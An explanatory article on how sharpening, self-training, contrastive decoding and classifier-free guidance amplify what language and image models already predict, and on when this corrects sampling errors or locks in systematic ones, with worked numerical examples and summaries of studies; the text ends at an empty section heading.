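# Amplifying what an AI model already believes: when it corrects errors and when it locks them in

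## How a model's own reading is amplified

Engineers can often improve a language model's output without teaching the model anything new. Some techniques work while the model is answering. Classifier-free guidance and contrastive decoding compare two predictions and exaggerate the difference between them, and activation steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. Other techniques retrain the model, either on its own answers (self-training) or to be more confident (entropy minimization). All of them strengthen something the model already represents, and none uses an outside source of truth, so whether they help depends a good deal on what kind of mistake the model was making.

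Suppose a user types "Move Wednesday's meeting forward two days" and means Monday, but an assistant built on a language model moves the meeting to Friday. English allows both interpretations, and the model may well have given Monday a substantial probability before choosing Friday. A model's *reading* of an input is the interpretation or answer it currently favours, and here that reading is wrong.

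A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating and rescaling the logits gives probabilities that sum to one, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Temperature* divides the logits before that conversion. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and in the limit of zero the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is, so low entropy means the model is confident. Reinforcement learning trains systems by scoring what they do. A *policy* is a rule for choosing outputs, in this case the model itself; a *reward* is the score an output earns; and a *rollout* is one complete sampled answer, including its reasoning.

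### Sharpening

*Sharpening* moves probability toward the outputs that a model already rates highest, with no outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it as any process that tilts a base policy toward answers with a higher *self-reward*, a score derived from the base policy alone. The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole answer. Others are that log-probability divided by the answer's length, the number of sampled answers that agree, and the grade the model gives its own work when prompted.

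Self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, so Huang and colleagues explain how sharpening could help by appealing to what earlier work called *hidden knowledge*. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished answer, but finding the most probable answer among exponentially many is, in the worst case, NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A model may therefore hold a better answer than the one it usually produces, and sharpening makes it more likely to produce that better answer. The theory assumes that the most probable answer is also *correct*.

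Their experiments, mostly on small open models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, partly support the assumption. For each question they drew up to 50 answers and kept the one the model rated most probable. This beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were more mixed, though every model gained on at least one task and every task showed a gain with at least one model. Performance sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, which Huang and colleagues attribute to two causes. When a model was poor at the task, as Llama-3.2-3B sometimes was, its probabilities were a poor guide to quality. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school word problems, selecting by probability favoured short answers, because every additional token lowers an answer's probability, and short answers leave out the working.

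They then trained models on the selected answers, so that a single sample could be as good as an answer selected from fifty. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on greedy decoding by 19 percent on competition mathematics and 2 percent on the grade-school problems. These figures are on the favourable side because the researchers chose model-task pairs on which selection had already worked and reported the best checkpoint of each training run.

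The simplest way to sharpen a model's distribution is to raise the probability of every possible answer to some power α greater than 1, then rescale so that the results sum to one. Likely answers gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones, but their order stays the same, because the larger of two probabilities is still larger after both are raised to the same positive power. Training can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues show that if a model is rewarded with its own log-probability and penalized with strength β for drifting from the base policy, the optimal policy is exactly the base policy sharpened with α = 1 + 1/β. When β = 1, this means squaring the probabilities before rescaling, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely answer.

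*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that lowering the temperature is different from raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power. Temperature rescales probabilities at every token, whereas the power rescales them once, over complete sequences (*Power-SMC*, 2026). In a variant of Karan and Du's two-token example, the possible answers are *ab* with probability 0.40, *ba* with 0.35 and *bb* with 0.25. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities gives 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, so *ab* remains the most likely answer. A temperature of one half instead squares and rescales each next-token distribution separately. The probabilities for the first token change from 0.40 for *a* and 0.60 for *b* to 0.31 and 0.69. Sharpening the second token as well gives final probabilities of 0.31 for *ab*, 0.46 for *ba* and 0.23 for *bb*, so *ba* becomes the most likely answer. This happens because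 *b* is the more likely first token only when the probabilities of *ba* and *bb* are added together, and sharpening the first token increases that advantage.

Huang and colleagues show that greedy decoding is certain to find the most likely answer if that answer holds more than half of the total probability, because the token that continues it must then have a probability above one half at each step. If no answer holds more than half, greedy decoding may miss the most likely one.

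Karan and Du also built a sampler that approximates the distribution obtained by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power. It picks a random position in a draft, regenerates everything after it, and keeps or discards the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. With enough repetitions, this converges on the intended distribution. On three models of up to 7 billion parameters, the sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, which the trained models had practised, and beat it on a set of programming problems. Unlike reinforcement learning, it used no rewards for correct answers. Evidently, small models often assign a high probability to the correct solution to problems like these but fail to produce it on the first attempt.

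Several rollouts can end in the same final answer. Suppose *ba* and *bb* are two wordings of one answer. That answer then has a probability of 0.60 and is the *modal answer*, the one the model would give most often if sampled without limit, even though the single most probable rollout is *ab*. Cubing the rollout probabilities gives *ab* 0.52 of the total, so the modal answer loses its majority. Sharpening preserves the order of whatever it is applied to, but applying it to rollouts can still change which final answer is most probable. Using agreement among samples as a self-reward avoids this by adding up all the rollouts that share a final answer.

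### Contrast

*Contrast* brings in a second prediction, the *reference prediction*, which may come from a weaker model, or from the same model with less information or a different prompt. The method amplifies the difference between the two. If p is the model's own distribution and p_ref the reference, the new distribution q is

log q = log p + (γ − 1)(log p − log p_ref),

up to the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. The number γ is the *guidance weight*. At γ = 1 nothing changes, and at γ = 2 the whole difference goes in once more on top of the original. Another way to write the rule is that q is proportional to p^γ divided by p_ref^(γ − 1). If the reference rates all answers alike, the division has no effect after rescaling, and what remains is sharpening by a power.

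Suppose that in the meeting example the model gives a probability of 0.5 to Friday (A), 0.3 to Monday (B) and 0.2 to asking the user which day is meant (C). The table shows the effects of squaring and of contrast at γ = 2 with two different references. For example, the values in the third row are 0.5²/0.7 = 0.357, 0.3²/0.2 = 0.45 and 0.2²/0.1 = 0.40, each divided by the sum of the three.

| Method | A: Friday | B: Monday | C: ask | Entropy (bits) |
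|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Squaring | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| Contrast with reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Contrast with reference (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1.17 |

Squaring raises the odds of Friday, the wrong reading, over Monday from 1.7:1 to 2.8:1, so a later hint, such as a mention that the user is away on Friday, must be stronger to change the model's answer. This is *lock-in*: an intervention makes a wrong reading more probable and harder to reverse. Pushing away from the second reference, which leans toward Monday, raises the odds even more, to 3.7:1. The first reference prefers Friday more strongly than the model does, so pushing away from it makes Monday the most probable answer. Monday's lead is small, since the entropy of 1.58 bits is almost the maximum for three answers.

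At γ = 2, Monday overtakes Friday if the reference's odds for Friday over Monday exceed the *square* of the model's own odds. The model's odds are 5 to 3, which squared is about 2.8, and the reference's are 3.5. At larger weights, the threshold falls toward the model's unsquared odds, so the reference needs to favor Friday only slightly more strongly than the model does. But larger weights can also favor answers the model considers unlikely. With the first reference and γ = 3, the winner is C, at 0.46, even though the model originally gave it the least probability. C wins because the reference gave it only 0.1, and dividing by a small number produces a large one. Contrast methods often guard against this by allowing only tokens that the main model rates fairly highly.

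The formula doesn't take into account which day the user meant. If the user had meant Friday instead of Monday, the first reference would have pushed the model away from the correct reading, and the second would have reinforced it. The choice of reference determines which of the model's leanings are treated as mistakes, so whoever chooses it is guessing where the model goes wrong.

The same bet can be written as arithmetic on errors. Suppose both predictions aim at the same correct log-probabilities, and that for some answer the model misses by e and the reference by e_ref. Substituting into the formula, contrast returns the correct value plus an error of

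γe + (1 − γ)e_ref.

If the two errors are equal, the shared error e remains unchanged, however large the weight. If only the main model errs, the error grows by a factor of γ. If the reference makes the same mistake more strongly, the error shrinks, and with γ = 2 and e_ref = 2e it cancels completely. With the same γ, a larger reference error makes contrast overshoot. A reference error of 3e leaves an error of −e, the same size as the original but in the opposite direction, and 4e leaves one twice as big.

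*EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical version of this argument for language models fine-tuned on little data. Contrast reduces errors when the strong and weak models' errors move together and the weak model's are larger, but it adds noise when the errors are independent. With γ = 2 and reference errors twice the size of the main model's, perfectly aligned errors cancel, while independent ones combine into an error with about 2.8 times the main model's original spread. A weak reference therefore helps only if it is wrong in the same places and the same direction as the main model, and by more. An experiment on image generators in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) closely fits this arithmetic. When noise was added to the main network, a reference with twice as much noise undid the damage at a weight of 2,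 whereas a reference with a different kind of corruption brought no gain.

Real pairs of language models fall between the two extremes, so the gains are modest. In tests by Tao and colleagues, contrastive decoding on its own raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 0.5 points on legal questions and 1.2 points on logic, and lowered it by 0.4 points on mathematics. The multiplication of unshared errors also causes a practical problem. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) examines attempts to speed up contrastive decoding by using small, fast models in place of the two large ones to propose tokens. Contrast magnifies the errors of the stronger model's stand-in by the full guidance weight, and proposals that imitated the contrast did not consistently beat proposals that imitated only the stronger model.

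The error formula assumes that both predictions estimate the same distribution. When the reference is the same model without the user's prompt, they estimate different distributions, and part of the gap between them is the effect the prompt should have. Amplifying that gap pushes the output past the correct distribution even if neither prediction contains any error.

### Sampling error and systematic error

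Sharpening needs no reference, so it helps only if the model's most likely answer is right. In the meeting example, if the user had meant Friday, squaring the probabilities would have cut the model's chance of being wrong from a half to about a third. But the user meant Monday, so squaring lowered the chance of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.24.

A *sampling error* is a wrong output from a model whose most likely answer is right. Sampling again will often fix it, and sharpening makes it rarer. A *systematic error* is a wrong output that is the model's most likely answer, so sampling again tends to repeat it. Telling the two apart requires both repeated sampling and a source of correct answers, because the model's confidence alone doesn't show whether its answer is right.

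A model's most common answer to a problem may be one it gives less than half the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed a public set of 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45 percent because the wrong answers were scattered. The correct answer appeared at least once on 88 percent of the problems, which leaves 43 percent where the model produced it but gave a wrong answer more often. Voting over more samples does not correct these errors, because the vote settles on the most common answer.

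Whether larger models err more consistently or more erratically depends on the task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to models at least 30 times each and split the error into *bias*, which stays constant across attempts, and *variance*, which changes. They tested several leading models of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, as well as the open Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, which resampling can often reduce. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors tended to be more erratic, though the trend was noisy. So the few easy questions that a large model still gets wrong are disproportionately ones it gets wrong in the same way each time, and sharpening does little to correct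 those errors.

Bias in this sense is close to, but not identical to, systematic error. A model that answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time has some bias because its average answer differs from the truth, but its most common answer is right, so sharpening would help it.

The clearest example of systematic error comes from *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026), a study of software agents that operate phone apps. The study used Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, to turn screenshots of simulated Chinese-language apps into lists of the buttons, icons and text on the screen. A second model then decided what to tap. The first model misread about a quarter of the elements, mostly by leaving them out, and it tended to misread the same ones repeatedly. On new tasks, 93.2 percent of its errors fell on elements that it had already misread in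 an earlier set of about 2,000 screenshots, although those elements made up only 36 percent of what it read. Each time the model read an element, it was more than twenty times as likely to make an error if it had misread that element in the earlier set.

When the model misread an element in one session, it misread the same element in another session 73.2 percent of the time. If errors had occurred independently at the same rate, the figure would have been 30.9 percent. When the model got the same piece of text wrong in two sessions, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9 percent of the time.

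Some of this repetition is expected, because the simulator draws a repeated screen identically each time and the model decoded greedily, so the same picture would tend to produce the same mistake. Sampling at temperature 0.7 is a better test because it lets the model's answers vary. Recurrence fell to 61.1 percent, still about twice the rate for independent errors, and the model again misread 84.6 percent of the elements it had misread under greedy decoding. A model of the same family with twice the parameters repeated its errors at least as often, at 77.7 percent. For InternVL3-8B, a reader from another family, the excess over independent errors was much smaller, at 12 points, partly because it missed most elements, which left little room for recurrence above the independent rate.

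An agent that reread each screen and trusted the most common result would have kept most of these mistakes and become more confident in them. Correcting them took outside information. Xu and Wang fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter reader on the earlier screenshots, each paired with a correct list of its elements from the simulator. On screenshots kept out of training, the share of misread elements fell from 25.6 to 1.6 percent, and the agent's success rate on new instances of its tasks rose from 43.0 to 80.9 percent. On two apps left out of training, misreads also fell, from 26.3 to 7.6 percent, but the agent did not complete a measurably larger share of its tasks.

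## Classifier-free guidance in image generation

Contrast is standard in image generation, usually in a form called *classifier-free guidance*. The main prediction comes from an image model given the user's prompt, and the reference prediction comes from the same model without it. Amplifying the difference makes images clearer and closer to the prompt, but also more alike, and high weights distort them. Mathematicians have worked out exactly where guidance sends the samples in some simple cases, which helps explain how one operation can have all these effects.

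### From noise to image

A *diffusion model* makes an image by gradually removing noise. To train one, engineers add random noise of varying strength to real images and have a neural network predict the clean image from the noisy one. When the noise is heavy, many different images could have produced the noisy one, so the network's best prediction is a blurry average of them. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, obtains the network's prediction, moves a small part of the way toward it, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level. The main models that Karras and colleagues tested take 32 steps. Early steps settle the layout, and later ones add detail.

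Each prediction also gives an estimate of the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. The score points in the direction of change that would raise the image's probability fastest. If x is the noisy image, D(x) the predicted clean image and σ the strength of the noise, the score is approximately (D(x) − x)/σ², which points from the noisy image to the predicted clean one.

With guidance, the sampler obtains two predictions at every step, one with the prompt c and one without, and combines them:

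guided prediction = D(x) + γ(D(x, c) − D(x)).

This is the contrast formula again, applied to gradients of log-probabilities instead of the log-probabilities themselves. Suppose a model works directly on pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and predicts 0.6 for one pixel with the prompt and 0.5 without it. At γ = 3 the guided prediction is 0.8. At γ = 7 it is 1.2, which is above the maximum brightness and gives some idea of why strong guidance tends to oversaturate colours.

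Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to a 2021 method in which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol steered a diffusion model with a separate classifier. They pushed each noisy image in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for the desired class. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans replaced the classifier with the difference between the diffusion model's prompted and unprompted scores. By Bayes' rule, this difference equals the gradient of log p(c | x), the log-probability that a perfect classifier would assign to the prompt given the image. One network can supply both scores if engineers leave out the prompt in a random share of the training examples.

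Guidance improves image quality as well as agreement with the prompt. Researchers often measure quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. Karras and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, guidance at γ = 1.4 lowered a small model's FID from 2.56 to 2.23. They attribute the gain to the way diffusion models learn. Training heavily penalizes a network for leaving out any real image, so the network spreads some probability over implausible images too. Without a prompt, it has to cover every class at once and spreads probability even more widely. The difference between the predictions with and without the prompt therefore tends to point back toward plausible images. This is the favourable case in the error arithmetic, where the reference makes the same mistakes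 as the main model, but more strongly.

### Why guidance does not sample a sharpened distribution

Classifier-free guidance sharpens image distributions that already contain noise. At each noise level, the guided score is the gradient of the logarithm of p(x) · p(c | x)^γ, which gives more probability to images that fit the prompt c better, at the expense of the rest. Guidance is usually described as drawing finished images from a distribution proportional to this expression, but that would require sharpening the distribution of clean images first and then using its scores after noise is added. The two orders give different results because adding noise averages the probabilities of neighbouring images. For example, averaging 1 and 3 and then squaring gives 4, while squaring them first and then averaging gives 5. Lowering a language model's temperature token by token differs from sharpening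 whole answers for a similar reason.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) shows how far guided samples can depart from the sharpened distribution. Suppose the data consist of two classes that never overlap, such as two separate squares in a plane. A perfect classifier gives every point in the right-hand square a probability of 1 of belonging to the right-hand class, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The sharpened distribution is therefore the same as the class's original distribution for every γ above 1. But as γ rises, guided samples crowd toward the side of the square farthest from the other class.

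The crowding begins while the noise is still heavy and the noisy versions of the two classes overlap. Moving away from the left-hand class then makes a point look more like the right-hand class, even if it is already well inside the correct square. By the time the noise has faded enough to separate the classes, guidance has pushed the point to the edge. For two classes on separate intervals of a line, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that when γ is large, a guided sample almost certainly lands near the far end of its interval, and that its distance from that end shrinks as γ grows. If the classes are bell curves, which have no edge, samples keep moving outward into the tail.

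These results assume perfect scores. However, a strongly guided sample first swings past the edge of the data and then returns, and while it is outside it depends on scores in a region where the network has seen few training examples. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any level of average score error, however small, there are data distributions and score estimates for which strong enough guidance almost always leaves the sample outside the data. The required guidance weight grows extremely slowly as the error shrinks. The proof constructs one unfavourable case for each error level, so it shows that a low average error doesn't rule out this failure, but not that every small error causes it.

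Based on this swing, Chidambaram and colleagues suggested a practical rule of using the largest weight at which samples still move toward their class without turning back. In tests on the two squares and on handwritten digits, that weight was about γ = 4, which also gave the best-looking results. The rule didn't carry over to ImageNet, where samples didn't turn back even at γ = 25, so the researchers checked for pixel values outside the valid range instead. The largest weight they tried that produced none was γ = 5, which also gave the best-looking images.

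### Magnified features and fewer kinds of image

In the two-squares example the unprompted distribution is more complicated than the prompted one, because it contains both classes. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that in real models the unprompted distribution is the simpler one. Unprompted networks make poor images (the small ImageNet model has an FID of 11.67 without class labels, against 2.56 with them), so they model the unprompted distribution as a single broad bell curve. They model the prompted distribution as several bell curves, all at the same distance from the centre of the broad one. This lets them write down the guided distribution exactly.

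Their one-dimensional example has a prompted distribution with two equal bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, and an unprompted distribution with one bell curve centred at 0. All three have a standard deviation of 1. One can think of the prompt "a crane by a river", with construction cranes near −3 and birds near 3. Guidance does two things to this distribution:

- It multiplies the distance of each bell curve from the centre by γ, and the variance of each curve by γ as well. At γ = 10 the centres would move to −30 and 30.
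- It then reweights the result in favour of points that started from little noise. The weight is greatest at the point that a sampler would reach from a start of exactly zero noise, and it falls off on either side.

The reweighting is needed because real samplers start from ordinary noise, while the stretched distribution would require starting noise with γ times the usual variance. In the even example, the zero-noise point is 0, midway between birds and machines. Hardly any samples land there, but each group is shifted toward it.

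In an uneven example, 60 percent of the prompted distribution lies near 3 and 40 percent near −3. The zero-noise point falls within the larger group, and the formulas give that group a share of Φ(0.253√γ), which increases with γ. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the position and spread of the right-hand group in the even example, and the share of the larger group in the uneven one.

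| γ | Median of right-hand group | Width of its middle half | Share of larger group, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 60% |
| 3 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 67% |
| 10 | 27.0 | 2.6 | 79% |
| 20 | 54.7 | 3.4 | 87% |

At γ = 10, a typical bird is nine times as far from the centre as it should be, far outside the range of real examples, while the spread within the group has only doubled. The birds are something like caricatures, with features that are exaggerated and vary little relative to that exaggeration. The minority reading has also shrunk from 40 to 21 percent, although nothing in the prompt favoured either reading, and this is lock-in if the user wanted the less common one.

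Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the concentration is bounded. The reweighting acts roughly like multiplication by another bell curve, whose variance never falls below that of the original groups, however large γ becomes. Samples therefore don't collapse onto a single image. But the bound applies only to the curve's width and doesn't guarantee that a minority reading survives. In the uneven example, the larger group's share approaches 100 percent as γ grows.

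They looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter text-to-image model FLUX.2 Klein, and models they trained on ImageNet. They generated 10,000 images for each prompt or class at each weight and grouped them by similarity. Higher weights pushed each group away from the unprompted average, as the theory predicts, but had no net effect along randomly chosen directions. Within the groups, the samples leaned back toward the centre.

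To test which reading of an ambiguous prompt becomes more common under stronger guidance, Pfrommer and colleagues gave FLUX prompts that leave a detail open, such as whether an animal faces left or right or what colour a flower is. Starting from zero noise often produced broken images, so they removed only the coarse patterns in the starting noise, which determine the layout. They used the version that these near-zero starts produced at γ = 12 as the prediction, and a vision-language model counted how often it appeared among 512 ordinary samples at each guidance weight γ. For prompts that split almost evenly at γ = 1, the share of the predicted version grew with γ, though the other version still appeared at high weights. The main results show the five such prompts with the largest increases, so they are better evidence for the predicted direction of the effect than for its typical size.

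Their mathematics also assumes that the unprompted distribution is no wider than the distribution for each prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues call this unrealistic, because a distribution over all images should be much wider than one over a single kind. The figures in the table are therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

The same mechanism could amplify social bias. If most training pictures of surgeons show men, guidance may make the share of men even larger in images generated for the prompt "a surgeon". Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) propose this hypothesis in *How I Met Your Bias*, reasoning that guidance steers images toward an average representation of the class. They measure bias as the share of images in which the requested attribute appears with the one that usually accompanies it in the data. In experiments on coloured digits, on faces and with Stable Diffusion,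 they found that changing the sampling settings could raise or lower this share without any change to the trained model. The settings they consider include guidance strength, the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise added during sampling. They suggest that more randomness should help samples reach rarer images.

Roos and colleagues also warn that "amplification" makes sense only against a stated baseline. Comparing generated images with real-world statistics can't show whether a model exaggerates its training data or faithfully copies biased data. They cite earlier work on Stable Diffusion in which much of the apparent amplification of gender stereotypes came from comparing short test prompts with the detailed captions used in training. Some amplification remained after the researchers corrected for this difference.

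### Score errors that guidance activates

Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the network has learned its scores perfectly, but real networks have not. In *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, Luo, Yao and Li (2026) show that guidance can both enlarge the errors that already affect a model's images and turn harmless errors into harmful ones.

Part of a score error can be harmless, moving individual samples without changing how many end up in each place. Similarly, if people spread evenly around a circular track all walk in the same direction at the same speed, the crowd stays equally dense everywhere. An error w is harmless in this way under a density p if ∇·(pw) = 0, meaning that as much probability flows into every small region as flows out. Training and testing without guidance may never reveal such an error, because it doesn't change the distribution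 of images.

The prompted and unprompted predictions may each contain an error that circulates samples without changing the density of that prediction's own distribution. Guided samples follow neither distribution, so the same circulation can make them denser in some places and thinner in others, just as people walking around a track shift where the crowd is densest only if they are bunched up. Luo and colleagues call this *error activation*. It needs at least two dimensions, because samples can't circulate on a line.

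They measured the effect on a mixture of five bell curves in 20 dimensions, where the exact scores are known. They added artificial errors to these scores. Between 32 and 47 percent of the error, by squared size, was circulating, and the rest was ordinary. They then compared guided samples made with and without the errors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

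| γ | Divergence from ordinary errors | Divergence from activated errors | Activated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 5 | 3.03 | 0.43 | 12% |
| 10 | 2.74 | 7.83 | 74% |
| 12 | 2.48 | 19.36 | 89% |

Up to γ = 5 the total hardly changes. Between 5 and 12 it grows more than sixfold, and activated errors account for all of the growth. A second mixture, with skewed distributions in place of bell curves, gave similar figures. Luo and colleagues prove that for one class of bell-curve mixtures, the activated share tends to 100 percent as γ increases. They don't claim this always happens, because activated and ordinary errors can partly cancel. Because they built the errors by hand, the experiment doesn't show how much of a trained network's error circulates. The best FID on ImageNet comes from weights below 2, where activation in this test was negligible,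 but practitioners often use much higher weights.

Luo and colleagues propose filtering the scores. An exact score is the gradient of a single function, the log-probability. Because a gradient always points uphill, it can't include a circulating error. They therefore train a second network to represent such a function, fit its gradient to the original model's scores, and sample with that gradient. A perfect filter would remove the circulating error and leave the ordinary error untouched. In a simple mixture where the only errors were circulating ones, filtered samples closely matched those made with exact scores.

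The evidence on real images is limited to side-by-side comparisons on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, which Luo and colleagues judged by eye. Without guidance (γ = 1), the original and filtered models made nearly identical images, which fits the theory. At γ = 7.5 and 10, the original models' images were badly distorted. Most filtered versions had clearer outlines of aeroplanes, cars and animals, though saturated colours and background noise persisted at γ = 10. However, a filter trained on limited data may also change the ordinary error, so the comparison doesn't establish that removing activated errors caused the improvement. Even a perfect filter wouldn't correct a model that interpreted its prompt wrongly, because a mistaken bias towards one kind of image is also a landscape with a gradient.

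### Better on average, worse for some images

Despite these distortions, guidance provably lowers the average of 1/p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the probability that a perfect classifier would give the requested class after seeing the image. Li and Jiao (2025) prove this in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution*, without assuming that the data form bell curves or separate intervals. Without guidance, the expected value of this reciprocal stays constant as the sampler removes noise. Guidance moves each sample in the direction that lowers the reciprocal fastest, so the average falls. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) extend the proof in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, showing that the average falls or stays the same from any given starting noise. The improvement is largest where the prompted and unprompted scores differ most.

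An average of reciprocals depends mostly on the worst images. Suppose two images have class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.90. The reciprocals are 100 and 1.1, which average about 51. If guidance changes the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.50, the average reciprocal falls to 26, which counts as a large improvement. Yet the average probability has dropped from 0.46 to 0.26, and the image that was nearly perfect is now a borderline case. The theorem's guarantee, which mainly reflects improvement in bad samples, can therefore hold even when good ones get worse.

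Li and Jiao confirmed that guidance makes some samples worse. In one test, the requested class was a pair of bell curves centred at −1 and 1, and the other class was a single curve at 0. Guidance pushes samples away from the middle, but this sampler also adds noise at every step, so a sample that guidance pushed left early can end up closer to the middle than it would have without guidance. They ran 10,000 trials for each weight. In a second test, they generated 20,000 ImageNet pictures per weight with a pretrained model and estimated the class probabilities with a standard image classifier. In both tests, the average reciprocal of the class probability improved as the weight rose, but for all weights below γ = 11 some samples had a lower class probability with guidance than without it. Li and Jiao suggest developing methods that adapt the guidance to each sample.

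Class probability is also a narrow measure of quality. An image scores well if it clearly shows a surgeon or a crane, so a set of near-identical surgeons can score very well. Pfrommer and colleagues note that the Inception Score, a common measure based on classifier probabilities, keeps rising with the guidance weight after FID starts to get worse.

### Guiding with a worse version of the same model

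Removing the prompt makes the reference prediction less accurate, which is useful, but it also makes it a prediction for a different set of images, which leads to the exaggeration described above. Karras and colleagues separated these effects with *autoguidance*, in which the reference prediction comes from a smaller network with less training that receives the same prompt as the main model. Both networks are predicting for the same distribution, so the difference between their predictions should consist mostly of the weaker network's additional errors.

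For the small ImageNet model, the best reference was one size smaller and had received a sixteenth of the training.

| Method | FID, small model | FID, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Classifier-free guidance at some noise levels only | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 |

Most of the benefit came from the shorter training. A full-size reference model with less training gave an FID of 1.51, whereas a smaller one with full training gave 2.13. Autoguidance also works without any prompt or label, when classifier-free guidance has nothing to contrast. In that setting, it lowered the FID from 11.67 to 3.86. It also preserved a wider range of compositions in sample images. As the weight rose, classifier-free guidance turned an unusual picture of a palace into an idealized one, while autoguidance idealized it much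 less.

Training the extra reference added only 3.6 percent to the training compute for the small model. Obtaining a suitable reference for a large image generator is the greater obstacle, because developers rarely release early snapshots of smaller versions and often change the training data partway through, so a snapshot may have learned a different distribution. Some methods avoid the second model by making the worse prediction with the main network, for example by disturbing its inputs or its attention maps, the internal weights that relate one part of an image to another. Karras and colleagues leave open whether such methods would add anything to autoguidance. They tried to make a reference by damaging an intact main model, which did not work at all, and they take this as further evidence that the reference must share the main model's weaknesses.

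Like every contrast method, autoguidance leaves a misreading of the prompt in place if both models share it equally, and strengthens one that only the stronger model has. FID gives little information about either case, because it compares whole collections of images and doesn't check whether each one matches its prompt.

### Guiding only at some noise levels

A simpler way to reduce the side effects is to vary the guidance weight during sampling. Several groups found that guidance causes most of these effects at high noise levels. The prompted and unprompted predictions differ greatly in content there, and amplifying the difference pushes all the samples toward a similar layout. Guidance improves image quality mainly later. One method therefore applies guidance only in a middle range of noise levels. For the small ImageNet model, this lowered the FID from 2.23 to 1.68. With guidance off at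 the start, the sampler could also use stronger guidance later, and the best weight rose from 1.4 to 2.1. The same restriction made the results of autoguidance somewhat worse. Karras and colleagues infer that autoguidance is useful at every noise level, as one would expect if both predictions target the same images.

The crane example suggests why the timing of guidance matters. Under heavy noise, birds and machines are hard to tell apart, and a sample can still become either. Guidance at this point multiplies any slight pull toward the larger group, so samples that would have joined the smaller group join the larger one instead. Once a sample has clearly become a bird or a machine, guidance exaggerates its features but no longer changes which one it is. A sampler that kept γ at 1 until then would preserve the original split of 60 to 40 but would not correct it, so a user who wanted the less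 common kind of crane would still get the wrong one 60 percent of the time.

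## Guidance toward the prompt in language models

Language models can use classifier-free guidance without extra training. An image generator has to be trained to work without a prompt, but a language model can already continue a passage without having seen the beginning, because it trains on limited stretches of text. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from images to text. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the prompt and the text written so far, and once from that text alone. The contrast formula then amplifies the difference. This takes about twice the usual computation. For example, after the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", guidance raises the scores of words about dragons and cathedrals and lowers those of "Queensland" and "1913". If the second prediction leaves out only a retrieved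 document instead of the whole prompt, guidance amplifies the influence of that document.

The reference prediction can also come from a *negative prompt*, which describes output the user does not want. Sanchez and colleagues tried this on GPT4All-J, an early open chat assistant, to strengthen the effect of its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The main prediction used an edited instruction, such as one to write a sad response, and the reference used the assistant's default instruction. Volunteers compared guided and unguided answers without knowing which was which. At γ = 3, they judged the guided answer better at following the system prompt 75 percent of the time and more relevant to the user's question 52 percent of the time. Relevance began to suffer at γ = 4.

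### Lower entropy and fewer rare successes

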